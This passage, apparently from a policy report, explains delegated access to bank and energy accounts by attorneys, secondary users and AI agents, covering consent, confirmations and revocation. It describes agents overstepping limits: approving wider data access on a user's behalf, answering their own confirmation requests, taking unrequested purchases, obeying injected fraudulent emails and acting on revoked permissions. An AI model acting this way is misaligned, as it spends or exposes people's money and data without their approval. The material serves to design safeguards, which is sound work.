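Rosa can give Ines some kinds of help without a power of attorney. Under Australia's Consumer Data Right, an adult account holder can name another adult as a secondary user, who isn't a joint holder but can authorise an accredited company to receive data from the account. If Ines lived in Australia and wanted Rosa's budgeting app to find her a cheaper electricity tariff, she could name Rosa as a secondary user on her electricity account. Rosa could then authorise the company that runs the app, if it is accredited, to receive the account's data.

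According to Consumer Data Right's *Secondary users in the energy sector* (2025), Ines would first have to nominate Rosa as an authorised representative, which entitles Rosa to get information such as electricity use from the supplier. Ines would then have to separately instruct the supplier to treat Rosa as a secondary user. If she asked for this before nominating Rosa, the supplier should explain that the nomination was missing and offer to set it up.

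In banking, a secondary user must already be able to make transactions on the account, according to Consumer Data Right's *Secondary users in the banking sector* (2025). A parent who wants her daughter to share bank data but not spend money can't use this arrangement. The energy version is better suited to someone who only needs information.

An energy secondary user can share account, billing and metering data, details of the customer's tariff, and records of equipment such as solar panels. A banking secondary user can share account and transaction data and product details. Both can share their own name and contact details but not the account holder's.

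The provider must give the account holder an online service that shows what the secondary user has authorised and lets her withdraw the instruction. The provider must also notify her when the secondary user changes or withdraws an authorisation, or when one expires. But it doesn't have to let her block one company while keeping the secondary user. If Ines disliked the company behind Rosa's agent, she might have to remove Rosa as a secondary user.

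### Why sharing can restart

Data flows from Ines's account only while three permissions are in place: Rosa's status as a representative, Ines's instruction, and Rosa's authorisation for the company. The rules treat these separately, so if one ends, the others don't always end with it.

| Event | What happens to the other permissions | What it takes to restart sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa loses her status but has her own eligible account with the supplier | The instruction and authorisation remain | Ines restores Rosa's status, and the supplier must resume sharing |
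| Rosa loses her status and has no other eligible account there | The instruction remains, but the authorisation expires | Ines restores Rosa's status, and Rosa authorises the company again |
| Ines withdraws the instruction, and Rosa has her own eligible account there | Rosa's status and authorisation remain | Ines gives a new instruction |
| Ines stops being eligible to share data with the supplier | The instruction expires | Ines becomes eligible again and gives a new instruction |

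In the first case, nobody has to approve the company again. Suppose Ines removes Rosa as her representative in March, then restores her in September so that Rosa can query a bill. If the authorisation is still current, the supplier must resume sending data to Rosa's agent, even if both women have forgotten about it. To stop the sharing for good, Ines should also withdraw the instruction. When Ines restores Rosa, the supplier could help by listing what will restart before she confirms.

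The scheme also makes it easy to mix up the two women's accounts. If Rosa has her own account with the same supplier, one authorisation can cover both, and the provider must not require separate authorisations unnecessarily. This saves Rosa time, but an agent that receives both sets of data under one consent could treat all the data as hers. The agent's software should label each account with its owner and Rosa's role before passing the data to the model.

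### The chain from Ines to the savings account

With a power of attorney, the agent's authority over Ines's money has to pass through Rosa. Suppose the care home sends a bill for £800. The bank should pay it from Ines's savings only if all four of these conditions hold when the agent's request arrives:

- V: Ines's power of attorney is valid.
- R: Rosa is still an attorney under it, and any other attorney who must agree has done so.
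- S: the power allows this payment.
- G: Rosa, acting as Ines's attorney, has authorised this agent to make it.

In symbols, the bank may pay only if

V ∧ R ∧ S ∧ G.

The agent's credential can prove only that the power of attorney was granted. If Ines revoked the power yesterday, the credential may still be genuine and unexpired even though the power is no longer valid. In Blackburn and colleagues' proposed design, the record of a grant is permanent, but the software checks whether the grant is still valid each time someone relies on it. The record also specifies whether the agent may pass its authority on, and for Ines's savings it should forbid this.

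Frequent checks matter because powers can end without anyone telling the bank. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers with attorneys, and 2% of the powers end each year, spread evenly, with no notice to the bank. If the bank checks each power once a year, the average ended power stays in use for six months, so at any time about

200 × 0.5 = 100

attorneys have access that they should have lost. With daily checks, the average is 0.3.

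Daily checks would be difficult in England and Wales because the bank needs an access code from the donor or an attorney. An attorney whom Ines has removed has little reason to provide one. The bank can ask for a new code at set intervals and before unusually large payments, and suspend the attorney's access if it doesn't receive one. It should make an exception for essential bills, so that a late code doesn't leave Ines's care home unpaid. It should also act at once on any notice from Ines that the power has ended.

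The credential also has to record Rosa's role, as the £90 token for the joint account did. For the savings, it should name the donor (Ines), her attorney (Rosa) and the agent Rosa authorised.

### When one login covers both people's money

When the agent in the earlier example paid Rosa's £90 electricity bill from her mother's savings, it created a legal problem as well as a technical one. Rosa had the power to move the money, but the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* forbids attorneys to profit from their position, and paying an attorney's electricity bill isn't a customary gift. The code also requires attorneys, in most cases, to keep the donor's money separate from their own. An agent that sees both people's accounts in one list can break both rules while trying to help.

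The agent can also make the opposite error. If it pays the £800 care-home bill from the joint account, it spends Tom's money on Ines. If Rosa asks it to "move my spare cash to the best savings rate", it may transfer £6,000 of her mother's money into an account in Rosa's name.

Some of these mistakes are easy to detect in code. Before money leaves a donor's account, the bank can check whether it is going to the attorney's own account or paying a bill in the attorney's name. The bank shouldn't refuse every such payment, because Rosa may be owed money for groceries she bought for her mother. It should pause the agent, ask Rosa to confirm the reason herself, and keep her answer with the payment record.

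The bank should also make Rosa choose a role when she logs in, and show only the accounts that go with it. She would see the savings when acting as Ines's attorney and the joint account when acting for herself. Switching roles takes a few seconds. An agent that needs both roles should hold a separate credential for each. The log would then show Rosa's role for every payment, which would help her keep the financial records the law requires.

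### When providers turn attorneys away

Strict checks can exclude people who are legally entitled to act. In the survey that NCCUSL cites, 63% of responding lawyers reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept a power of attorney, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. The organisers sent the survey mainly to specialists in wills and elder law, and received 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions.

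Those figures show that refusals were widespread, but not the share of powers of attorney that providers refused. A lawyer who had 100 powers accepted and one refused could still have reported occasional difficulty. The survey also dates from 2002, before online confirmation, AI agents and the Uniform Act's penalties, so it can't show how often providers refuse powers now.

There seems to be no comparable figure for how many families share a password instead, but it is easy to see why they might. Suppose Ines's care-home bill is due on Friday and the bank's telephone agent keeps asking Rosa to verify herself as the account holder. Rosa knows her mother's password and could use it to pay the bill in two minutes.

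Once she does, any limits Ines placed on her attorney no longer apply, because the bank doesn't know an attorney is involved. The password will also keep working after the power ends, perhaps after Ines dies.

Attorneys with older documents are among the most likely to have trouble. The online service doesn't cover LPAs registered before 2016, or powers from Scotland, Northern Ireland or abroad. It also excludes enduring powers of attorney, an older English type that *Using the donor's LPA* tells attorneys to show on paper. A bank whose agent accepts only an access code will turn all these attorneys away, even though their documents may be valid.

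A lasting power of attorney has only one registered paper copy, and posting it to a company can take days. If Rosa sends it to the electricity supplier, her brother may be unable to use it at the bank unless he has a certified copy.

A provider can reduce these problems without weakening its checks.

1. Ask early in the call whether the person is acting for someone else, before asking her to verify as the account holder.
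2. Give each attorney her own login, linked to the donor's account and limited to what the power allows.
3. Accept paper documents through staff or a secure upload, and let the attorney track their progress.
4. Arrange for urgent bills to be paid while the check is under way, for example by having staff contact the donor or pay a care home she already uses.
5. Let attorneys register an agent for routine tasks if other customers can, and require the attorney's own approval for decisions that need judgement.
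6. Record how many genuine attorneys fail to get access and how long the others wait.

The last measure would also provide evidence that is now missing. If many attorneys abandon the process and the donors' logins are then used from new devices, families are probably sharing passwords. The bank should contact these families and offer each attorney a separate login, because blocking the donor's login could leave nobody able to pay the donor's bills.

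## Handling utility accounts tied to a home and a meter

If Ines moves house, she keeps her savings account, but her electricity meter stays at the old address and starts measuring the next occupant's use. An energy supplier therefore has to know which meter each customer is responsible for and between which dates, as well as whether a caller is the account holder.

### A bill payer, an address and a meter

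A supplier's record links the person who pays to an address and a meter. In Great Britain, a meter point administration number identifies each connection to the electricity grid, so the number stays the same when the occupant changes.

The people living in a home often don't match the utility's account record. Four students may share a house with only one of them named on the account. A landlord may pay the bill for a flat she has never lived in. A converted house may have two flats with separate meters and almost the same address.

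In the students' house, the half-hourly readings from a smart meter reflect the habits of all four. If the bill payer lets an agent access these readings, the agent learns about three people who never agreed to that access. Rules for joint accounts don't help, because those three don't hold the account.

The next occupant can also inherit a meter's settings. *Tackling energy debt when moving home* (2026), from the British energy regulator Ofgem, notes that people can already move into a home where the meter is in prepayment mode and supplies electricity only while it has credit.

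### When consent outlives a tenancy

Suppose Rosa rents her flat, and on 1 January she lets the company behind her agent collect her half-hourly readings for a year. She moves out on 31 March and Amina moves in the next day. If the permission depends only on the meter number, it keeps working until the end of December. The company then receives

275 days × 48 readings = 13,200 readings

of Amina's electricity use. They could show when she gets up and when she is away. She can't withdraw a consent that she doesn't know about, and according to Citizens Advice, a charity that represents energy consumers, people currently have no way to find out who is reading their smart-meter data.

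The risk is greater when the person leaving is a former partner. If Tom had authorised an app before he and Rosa separated, he could use it to tell whether she was at home. The account holder and the meter would be the same, so a supplier that looks only for a new account holder would miss that Tom had left.

According to a UK government analysis, suppliers must stop a new occupant from seeing the previous occupant's data on the home's smart-meter network without the previous occupant's consent. This existing rule protects Rosa's past readings from Amina, but Amina also needs her own data protected from Rosa's agent.

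Consent should therefore depend on occupancy as well as the meter. If C is the period that Rosa's consent covers and O is the period when she was responsible for the meter, the company may have only the readings taken during

C ∩ O.

Here C is the whole year and O ends on 31 March, so the company is allowed to have the readings from January to March. The supplier has to check when the meter took each reading, not just when the agent asks for it. In May, Rosa's agent may still fetch her March readings to check the final bill, but not April's.

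This works only if the supplier knows when she moved. If Rosa reports the move on 21 April, the company may already have 20 days of Amina's readings. The supplier should stop sending readings, tell the company which days' readings it should not have received, and ask it to delete them. It should also suspend old consents when a new person registers at the address, in case Rosa never reports the move. A change of supplier alone is a poor reason to suspend consent, because Rosa might switch supplier and stay in the flat.

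### Great Britain's Consumer Consent Solution

Ofgem's *Consumer Consent Solution Consultation* (2024) proposed a digital service through which people could grant, review and withdraw consent to share their energy data. After the consultation received 50 responses, Ofgem's *Consumer Consent Decision* (2025) gave responsibility for the service to the Retail Energy Code Company (RECCo), a not-for-profit body that oversees the rules of the retail energy market.

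Ofgem favoured a hybrid design, in which a central portal would handle consents, with common rules for checking identity, and the readings would stay with the companies that already hold them. It left the final choice to RECCo. The first version covers smart-meter consumption data for homes and small businesses.

1. The company joins a trust framework, a shared set of rules and checks by which participants recognise one another. PayPoint announced in May 2026 that RECCo had appointed it and Raidiam, a digital identity firm, to deliver this framework.
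2. Rosa proves who she is and shows that she has a connection to the meter.
3. She approves the company's request, and the service records her consent.
4. The company that holds the readings accepts the consent and releases them.
5. Rosa can later see the consent in the portal and withdraw it. She can't use the portal to withdraw data that her supply contract requires her to share.

Step 2 checks Rosa's identity and her connection to the meter separately. A passport can show that the person is Rosa, but it doesn't contain her address. Her connection to the meter can also end while her identity stays the same, so the service needs a way to detect when she moves out.

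Ofgem's *Consumer Consent Solution Final Impact Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that the energy sector has dealt with the "landlord-tenant question" piecemeal. One benefit it lists for the scheme is a standard way to decide who has authority over the data, but it gives no rule for when a departing tenant's consent should end.

Ofgem first expected the service to open in autumn or winter 2026, but the impact assessment moved this to 31 March 2027. The Association of Meter Operators' *RECCo’s Draft Forward Work Plan for 2026–29* also gives March 2027 for the opening, and 2028 for adding more sensitive information, such as the register of customers who need extra support.

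### Costs and benefits

The impact assessment, which Ofgem published in January 2026, compares costs and benefits from 2025 to 2033 in three scenarios.

| Scenario | Benefits | Costs | Benefits divided by costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | £345.92m | £86.48m | 4.0 |
| Worst case | £100.49m | £101.27m | 0.99 |
| Best case | £564.38m | £71.69m | 7.87 |

The assessment's summary gives the best-case cost as £78.69m, but only £71.69m produces the stated ratio. Most of the set-up cost would fall on the industry. RECCo's set-up would cost £7m to £8.5m, while adapting other companies' systems would cost an estimated £14m to £20.6m.

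The benefits are much less certain. Part of the total comes from households using electricity at cheaper times, which could save the system £1.6 billion to £2 billion a year. Ofgem credits the consent service with 1% of this, or £16 million to £20 million. The 1% is a judgement based on discussions with experts, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

The other main benefit is lower bills for people who share their data. Ofgem estimates these savings at between £8.9m and £69.8m a year. Nearly half of the higher figure comes from one group, 3.4 million lower-middle-income retired households. If 10% of them used the service and each saved £100 a year, they would save about £34m in total. If only 1% used it, they would save £3.4m. The financial case therefore depends heavily on whether retired people find the service easy to use.

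### Energy UK's objections and Citizens Advice's conditions

*Consumer Consent Solution* (2026), the response from the energy industry trade body Energy UK to RECCo's design consultation, opposed the scheme as proposed. One of its main objections is that the portal would give customers an incomplete picture. In 2025, Ofgem had decided to make suppliers record the consents they already held, so that customers would have "one version of the truth". The later design leaves out existing consents and makes participation voluntary for some other companies that use smart-meter data.

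Citizens Advice makes much the same complaint but draws the opposite conclusion. It has called for a consent portal since 2013, and reports that in 2024, 92% of consumers thought it important to be able to opt out of sharing their smart-meter data. It wants the portal to show at least all access through the central smart-meter data network, including access that doesn't rely on consent. Its earlier prototype did this. Energy UK instead wants Ofgem to reconsider whether principles or an industry code of practice would be more practical.

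For people who move home, Citizens Advice has the stronger argument. Amina most needs to see consents given before she moved in. A portal that omits them could show her an empty list while Rosa's agent is still reading her meter. A code of practice might improve companies' behaviour, but it wouldn't by itself show her who has access.

Energy UK has a good case for repeating the cost-benefit analysis. Ofgem's January figures assumed that suppliers would record existing consents. Leaving those consents out should reduce suppliers' costs, but it also makes the service less useful.

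Energy UK also objects to requiring photo ID, and to checks as strict as those for NHS records. It argues that a service can verify occupancy without a photograph. Photo ID makes it harder to pose as Rosa, but it wouldn't stop the real Rosa from approving access to a flat she has left. Evidence of current occupancy does more than photo ID to protect the next tenant.

Another objection is that the proposal lets only people registered at the address give consent, which is a problem for people who need help. Energy UK cites a Lloyds Bank finding that 11 million adults help others use online banking. If Ines can't let Rosa manage her energy consents, Rosa may log in as Ines. Much of the financial case depends on retired households, and some of them will need this kind of help. Australia's scheme already lets energy customers nominate a representative.

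Energy UK wants more thought given to guest accounts, including a record of who gave or removed each consent, and to customers who face economic abuse. An abusive partner could use that record to see that a victim had removed his access, so the portal would need an exception for people at risk, like Australia's.

### Letters of authority, Green Button and a Californian form

British businesses often buy energy through brokers. The business signs a letter of authority, which tells suppliers that the broker may deal with them on the business's behalf. Some letters cover only requests for information, while others let the broker agree contracts. The UK government consulted on regulating brokers and similar businesses in *Regulating Third-Party Intermediaries (TPIs) in the retail energy market*.

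A broad letter authorising a broker causes the same problem as a donor's vague written instruction. If it lets the broker "act for us in all energy matters", an AI agent may conclude that the broker can sign a three-year contract. Staff should therefore turn each letter into a list of permitted actions before an agent uses it. The Consumer Consent Solution won't replace these letters at launch, because its first version excludes special broker arrangements and customers with several meters.

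In the United States, many utilities use Green Button, a standard for sharing energy data. Customers can download their own usage as a file, or use OAuth to authorise the utility to send it to a company automatically. Green Button covers only data, so a company that can read Rosa's usage this way can't use that access to change her tariff.

Customers who want someone to do more need another kind of authorisation. Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, has a form with seven numbered permissions, and the customer initials each one she wants to grant.

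| Permission on the form | What it lets the other person do |
|---|---|
| Billing records and usage data | Read |
| Letters about rates, contracts and billing adjustments | Read |
| Investigation of a bill | Ask the utility to look into it |
| Special metering and detailed meter data | Ask for a change, and read |
| Rate analysis | Ask the utility to compare rates |
| Rate change | Ask for a change |
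| Balances and disconnection notices | Read |

The customer also lists the accounts and chooses whether the authority lasts for a single request, one year, or a period of up to three years. The form is a good model for limiting an agent to particular actions. Software can treat each set of initials as permission to use one tool, and disable any tool whose space the customer left blank. Even someone with all seven permissions couldn't use the form to close the account or agree a payment plan.

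The form would need two changes before a supplier used it for AI agents. Its fourth permission covers both reading data and changing the metering, and these should be separate permissions. Its permission to change rates has no limit on cost. A customer should be able to restrict that permission to a named tariff, or to tariffs that meet conditions she has set.

### Reading, switching, paying and closing

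An agent that helps with energy bills might do four quite different things, and a supplier should ask for permission for each one separately.

| Action | Who can authorise it | What to check | Harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read usage data | The person responsible for the meter when it took the readings | The dates of the readings | A stranger learns the household's habits |
| Switch supplier | The account holder | The meter number and the exact contract she approved | The home moves to a contract she didn't want |
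| Agree a payment plan | The account holder | The debt, the instalment and the end date | She misses payments she can't afford |
| Close the account | The account holder | The moving date, the meter and a final reading | Someone still living there loses her tariff, or even her supply |

The limits described earlier for representatives and joint account holders apply here too.

"Manage my bill" is too vague an instruction for an agent that can agree to payment plans. Suppose Rosa owes £480 and can afford £40 a month. If the agent accepts six monthly instalments of £80, the plan covers the full debt, but she will probably miss the first payment. The grant should state the largest instalment she will accept.

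People who aren't on the account still need to tell the supplier things. A housemate should be able to report a power cut, and a landlord should be able to report that a tenant has left. The supplier's agent can record what they say without giving them access to the account. It should treat the landlord's report as a reason to contact the tenant, not as an instruction to close her account.

### One mistaken closure

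Suppose Ines lives at 12 Mill Road and Daniel lives upstairs at 12A, with the same supplier. Daniel is moving out, so his agent rings the supplier and asks it to close the account at "12 Mill Road". The supplier's agent closes Ines's account instead of Daniel's.

1. The supplier sends Ines a final bill, cancels her direct debit and ends her fixed tariff.
2. She keeps using electricity, so the supplier puts the address on a default contract. If this costs 5p more per unit and she uses 2,700 units a year, she will pay an extra £135 a year.
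3. Bills arrive addressed to "The Occupier". Ines ignores them because she thinks her direct debit is still paying, and a debt builds up.
4. The supplier switches her smart meter to prepayment mode to limit the debt. She doesn't know that she has to add credit, and her electricity goes off.

Meanwhile, Daniel's account is still open, and he receives bills for the next tenant's electricity.

Changes to how suppliers handle home moves could make such a mistake more dangerous. In December 2025, Ofgem asked for views on using smart prepayment to stop people from accidentally building up debt when they move. Scotland's official consumer advocate, Consumer Scotland, tentatively supports exploring this because so much energy debt arises when occupants change. But if the supplier switches the meter to prepayment as soon as an account closes, Ines could lose her electricity within days instead of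 months.

Several checks could prevent this. If the software lets Daniel's agent close only the account on which it passed verification, it can't close Ines's. The supplier can also compare the final reading with the meter's history. If Daniel's agent gives a reading of 8,412 and Ines's meter showed 23,907 yesterday, the request must be for another meter.

The supplier should also send a message to the contact details already on file for the account it is about to close. Ines would reply that she isn't moving. A customer who has really moved may not reply, but still shouldn't have to pay for the next occupant's electricity. If no reply comes, the supplier can end the customer's liability on the moving date but leave the meter's payment mode unchanged until it knows who lives there now. If nobody new has registered and electricity use continues in the same pattern, staff should check whether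 the previous customer ever left.

If the closure still goes through, reopening the account won't repair all the damage. The supplier has to restore Ines's tariff, direct debit and any record that she needs extra support, backdated to the closure, and cancel the debt that the mistake created. It can do this reliably only if it saved a copy of her record before closing the account. It also has to restore her data-sharing consents, but only those still valid when the account closed. Finally, it has to close Daniel's account from 30 April and cancel any bills for electricity used after he left.

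## Confirming actions, renewing consent and withdrawing authority

Mistakenly closing an account, as happened to Ines, is hard to undo, so a person should confirm any closure before the supplier acts. Reading out a balance doesn't need the same care. A provider therefore has to decide which actions an agent may take alone. It also has to decide how the customer can later end the agent's authority.

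### Sorting actions

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. It blocks the actions on one list, allows those on another and sends the rest to a person. A bank might start with this division:

| | Little damage | Serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Allow: move £20 between Rosa's own accounts | Allow up to a limit and notify her: move £5,000 between her own accounts |
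| Hard to undo | Allow within a narrow grant: pay £90 to her usual supplier | Ask her: pay a new payee, close an account, change the phone number that receives security codes |

The bank should block some requests outright, such as an agent's attempt to raise its own limit. It also shouldn't measure damage only in money. Changing a phone number costs nothing, but it can give a thief control of the account. Disclosing a bank statement can't be undone.

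### A month of 60 actions

Suppose an American customer's agent takes 60 actions in a month and makes four mistakes.

| Action | Number | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Look up balances and bills | 40 | None |
| Pay $100 or less to an existing payee | 14 | Pays a $90 electricity bill twice |
| Pay more than $100 to an existing payee | 3 | Pays the $1,200 rent from the wrong account |
| Pay $100 or less to a new payee | 2 | Pays $95 to a fraudster |
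| Change the phone number for security codes | 1 | Follows an instruction in a fraudulent email |

The bank could ask the customer for confirmation every time, only for amounts above $100, or only for new payees. The last row of the next table combines the two narrower rules and also requires confirmation for changes to security details.

| Rule | Requests to the customer | Mistakes she has a chance to stop |
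|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 60 | All four |
| Ask above $100 | 3 | The rent |
| Ask for every new payee | 2 | The fraudster |
| Ask for both, and for changes to security details | 6 | All except the duplicate bill |

A fraudster who knows about the $100 threshold can ask for $95, and the agent may not object. *ScamWorld* (2026), which tests web agents against online fraud, found that deceived agents sometimes treated a spending limit as approval of unexpected fees or payments to private individuals.

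Duplicate payments are common enough to need their own check. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), 175 of 960 payment runs were unsuccessful, and duplicate payment was the main failure in 55 of those. Software can stop duplicates without asking the customer anything by giving each bill one identifier, as described earlier.

### How people respond to repeated requests

Asking the customer to confirm every action works only if they read each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it showed them. Most of the permission requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

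An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. While the testers used the programming agent, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was arguing for that check. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so people guarding their own money may do better.

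If the customer in the example caught 13.6% of the mistakes she saw, asking every time would stop

4 × 0.136 ≈ 0.54 mistakes a month.

With six requests and a 17% catch rate, she would stop 3 × 0.17 = 0.51, almost as many as if she were asked every time, with a tenth of the interruptions. If the shorter list raised her catch rate above about 18%, it would protect her better.

Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily help them stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of those seven, while people who first set standing rules blocked 40%.

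The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved more of what the agent asked.

| Unrequested action | Approved by people asked about everything | Approved by rule-setters who were asked |
|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |

Some rule-setters had chosen "never" and so saw no requests, which could inflate the right-hand column. But even if we count everyone who didn't see the insurance request as refusing it, 19 of the 35 rule-setters, or 54%, approved it. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later instead of assigning everyone at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that a customer who picks "ask me" will look closely at each request.

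Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session.

A provider can reduce the number of approval requests without giving the agent more power. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping the steps that carry out one decision, so a customer could approve a tariff switch once instead of approving each of five calls to the supplier's software. The agent would need to ask again only if a step fell outside that decision.

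### What a confirmation should show

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four kinds of approval request on 80 people, who made 960 decisions. Half of the proposed actions broke a limit the user had set. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained the full invoices.

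| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last two versions contained the same facts, and the difference between their results was small enough to be chance. The evidence for showing more than a short description is stronger, but doing so takes more of the customer's time. At 33 seconds each, 60 requests a month would take 33 minutes, while six would take about three.

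For the care-home bill, Rosa's confirmation might read: "Pay £800 to Mill View Care Home from Ines's savings. You are acting as Ines's attorney. You last paid this home £800 on 1 December." Seeing the account and her role would help Rosa notice if the agent had chosen the wrong person's money, and the last sentence would help her spot a duplicate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also recommends showing whether the user can recover from the action, so the bank could add that it may be unable to get the money back.

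The bank should write this text from the payment instruction it is about to carry out. An agent that has misunderstood the bill will describe it wrongly, and one that a fraudster has manipulated may describe it misleadingly. Hossain and colleagues' design takes its facts from a separate record of what the agent did. If the payee or amount changes after Rosa approves, the bank should ask her again.

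In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A bank should therefore test its confirmation screens by including wrong payments and counting how many people approve them, rather than by asking people whether the screens are clear.

### A route the agent can't answer

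A confirmation request doesn't show that the customer approved an action if the agent can answer the request itself, as Tom's agent did by email. The same is true of a texted code if the agent can read the customer's messages.

South describes a standard called Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the agent asks the bank's authorisation server for approval and the server contacts Rosa separately, on her own device. The agent can do other work until she answers. The standard also lets the agent attach a message explaining its request. The bank should label this message as the agent's explanation and keep it apart from the payment details.

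The bank's app should require something only Rosa can supply, such as a fingerprint that unlocks a signing key on her phone. Asking her to confirm on a separate device isn't enough if the agent can control it too. If she doesn't reply, the bank should not make the payment. Customers without a smartphone need another route, such as a card reader or a call from staff to the number on file.

### Three years of renewed consent

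Renewing an agent's access also needs a person's approval. FDX, the data-sharing standards body, gives the example of a customer who asks an assistant to connect her bank account to an app and "keep it connected". The assistant completes the consent screens. After twelve months the consent comes up for renewal, and the assistant approves it. Six months later the app requests access to her investment accounts, and the assistant decides this fits her goals and approves that too. Three years after her instruction, nobody has asked her to confirm any of these approvals.

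FDX lists several remedies under discussion, including signed consent, stronger authentication for risky actions and time limits on delegation, though each solves only part of the problem.

| Remedy | Renewal at 12 months | Wider access at 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| End date, which the assistant may extend | Goes through | Goes through |
| End date, which only the customer may extend | Waits for her | Goes through |
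| Consent signed with a key the assistant can use | Goes through | Goes through |
| Consent signed with a key only she can use | Waits for her | Waits for her, if the bank requires a new signature |
| Her approval for wider access only | Goes through | Waits for her |

The first row is FDX's example, where the consent has already expired after a year. A signature adds a reliable record of what the customer agreed to, but only if the signed text is precise. If she signs "keep it connected", the app can argue that this covers the investment accounts.

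It is best for an agent's access to end on a set date unless the customer extends it, and for any wider access to need her approval. She should extend or widen access only through a channel where the agent can't answer for her. With yearly end dates, a customer with eight connected apps would get eight renewal requests a year, or one every six or seven weeks. The bank should remind her before a payment permission ends so that she doesn't miss a bill. The agent can safely reduce or end access without asking her.

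### Withdrawing authority step by step

Suppose Rosa decides to stop using her budgeting agent after it has scheduled a water payment for next week, sent an electricity payment that hasn't yet cleared and passed some work to a helper agent. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that pressing "cancel" may stop the task but leave a queued job, a scheduled payment or another agent's credential active.

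1. **End the grant.** The bank marks Rosa's original permission as over, issues no new tokens under it and has the payment server refuse any request that relies on it.
2. **End the tokens.** The bank cancels the access token and any refresh token, a longer-lived credential that an app can exchange for new access tokens.
3. **Change the password if the agent ever had it.** The bank should also log out every open session, and Rosa should check that the agent hasn't changed her contact details.
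4. **Review payments.** The bank lists everything the agent scheduled, and Rosa chooses what to keep. The water payment can continue under her own authority. Cancelling a token doesn't recall the electricity payment, so the bank has to ask the payment network whether it can still stop it.
5. **Tell the other agents.** The bank and the agent's company notify every service and helper that received authority from the grant.
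6. **Deal with stored data.** The company deletes what it no longer needs and stops the agent from using the rest.

The payment server's refusal in step 1 is essential. In Zhu and Wang's tests, an action scheduled before the withdrawal still went through when the system only cancelled the task or only stopped issuing new authority. The action was blocked when the service carrying it out also refused requests made under the old grant.

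Step 5 can remove too much or too little. Suppose the helper also works for a tax agent that Rosa authorised separately. *VERA* (2026) proposes that withdrawing one link should end access only for agents with no other valid route back to someone entitled to grant it. If G is the network of delegations, e is the withdrawn link and reach(G) is the set of agents with a valid route, the agents that lose access are

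reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

The helper therefore keeps its access for the tax work. It must not use the tax agent's authority to finish the budgeting agent's payments, so Zhu and Wang require any continuing work to move explicitly to a grant that covers it.

Some helpers may hold tokens that the bank can't cancel quickly. South suggests limiting how many times a credential works, which caps the loss if a withdrawal of authority takes effect late. If a token has three payments of up to £50 left, Rosa can lose at most £150.

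The bank should then tell Rosa which items have stopped, which are still running and which it can't confirm either way. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, a timeout never counts as a successful shutdown, and a bank should follow the same rule. The same steps are useful when a power of attorney ends.

### What the agent remembers

Ending a token leaves the company with the data it already has, as happens when one joint holder stops data sharing. FDX gives the example of an agent that has stored six months of transactions in its memory. Even if the company deletes the transactions, the agent may keep summaries of the customer's spending, which are harder to find.

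The agent may also store permissions in its memory. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with a cancelled rule and its replacement. None enforced the cancellation in every case. Two configurations returned the cancelled rule ahead of the current one, and agents using them took the unsafe action in 43% of 1,620 trials. In one of the two, the researchers had switched off a filter that normally hides expired records.

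Telling the agent to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37%, because nothing it read showed which rule was outdated. Removing cancelled records before the agent read them reduced the rate to zero. This was impossible for some systems, because they had never recorded the cancellation or didn't make it available to the application.

After Rosa withdraws her agent's permission to pay bills up to £100, her bank's server will refuse the agent's payments even if the permission is still in the agent's memory. But the agent may then try her card or an account at another bank. The agent's company should therefore remove the old permission from the agent's memory, and label stored data and summaries with the account they came from so that the company can find them later.

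### Why a shared password is all or nothing

Suppose Rosa has given her bank password to a budgeting agent, a tax agent and a shopping agent. If she stops trusting the shopping agent, changing the password locks out all three. She can't stop the shopping agent from paying while letting the tax agent keep reading her account, because all three log in as Rosa and the bank can't tell them apart. If each agent had its own access token, she could revoke one without affecting the others.

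If the login allows it, an agent with the account holder's password could change the password or the recovery email address and lock her out before she withdraws its access. And because the payments it schedules appear under her name, the bank can't list them separately for her to review.

### What a log must record

The bank's log has to separate Rosa's acts from the agent's. For the care-home payment, it might contain these entries:

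| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Person and capacity | Rosa, as Ines's attorney |
| Agent | Budgeting agent 7, and the company that runs it |
| Grant | The permission the agent relied on, its version and its end date |
| Action | Pay £800 from Ines's savings to Mill View Care Home |
| Request | From the agent at 09:14 |
| Approval | From Rosa at 09:31, by fingerprint on her phone |
| Confirmation | An exact copy of what her phone displayed |
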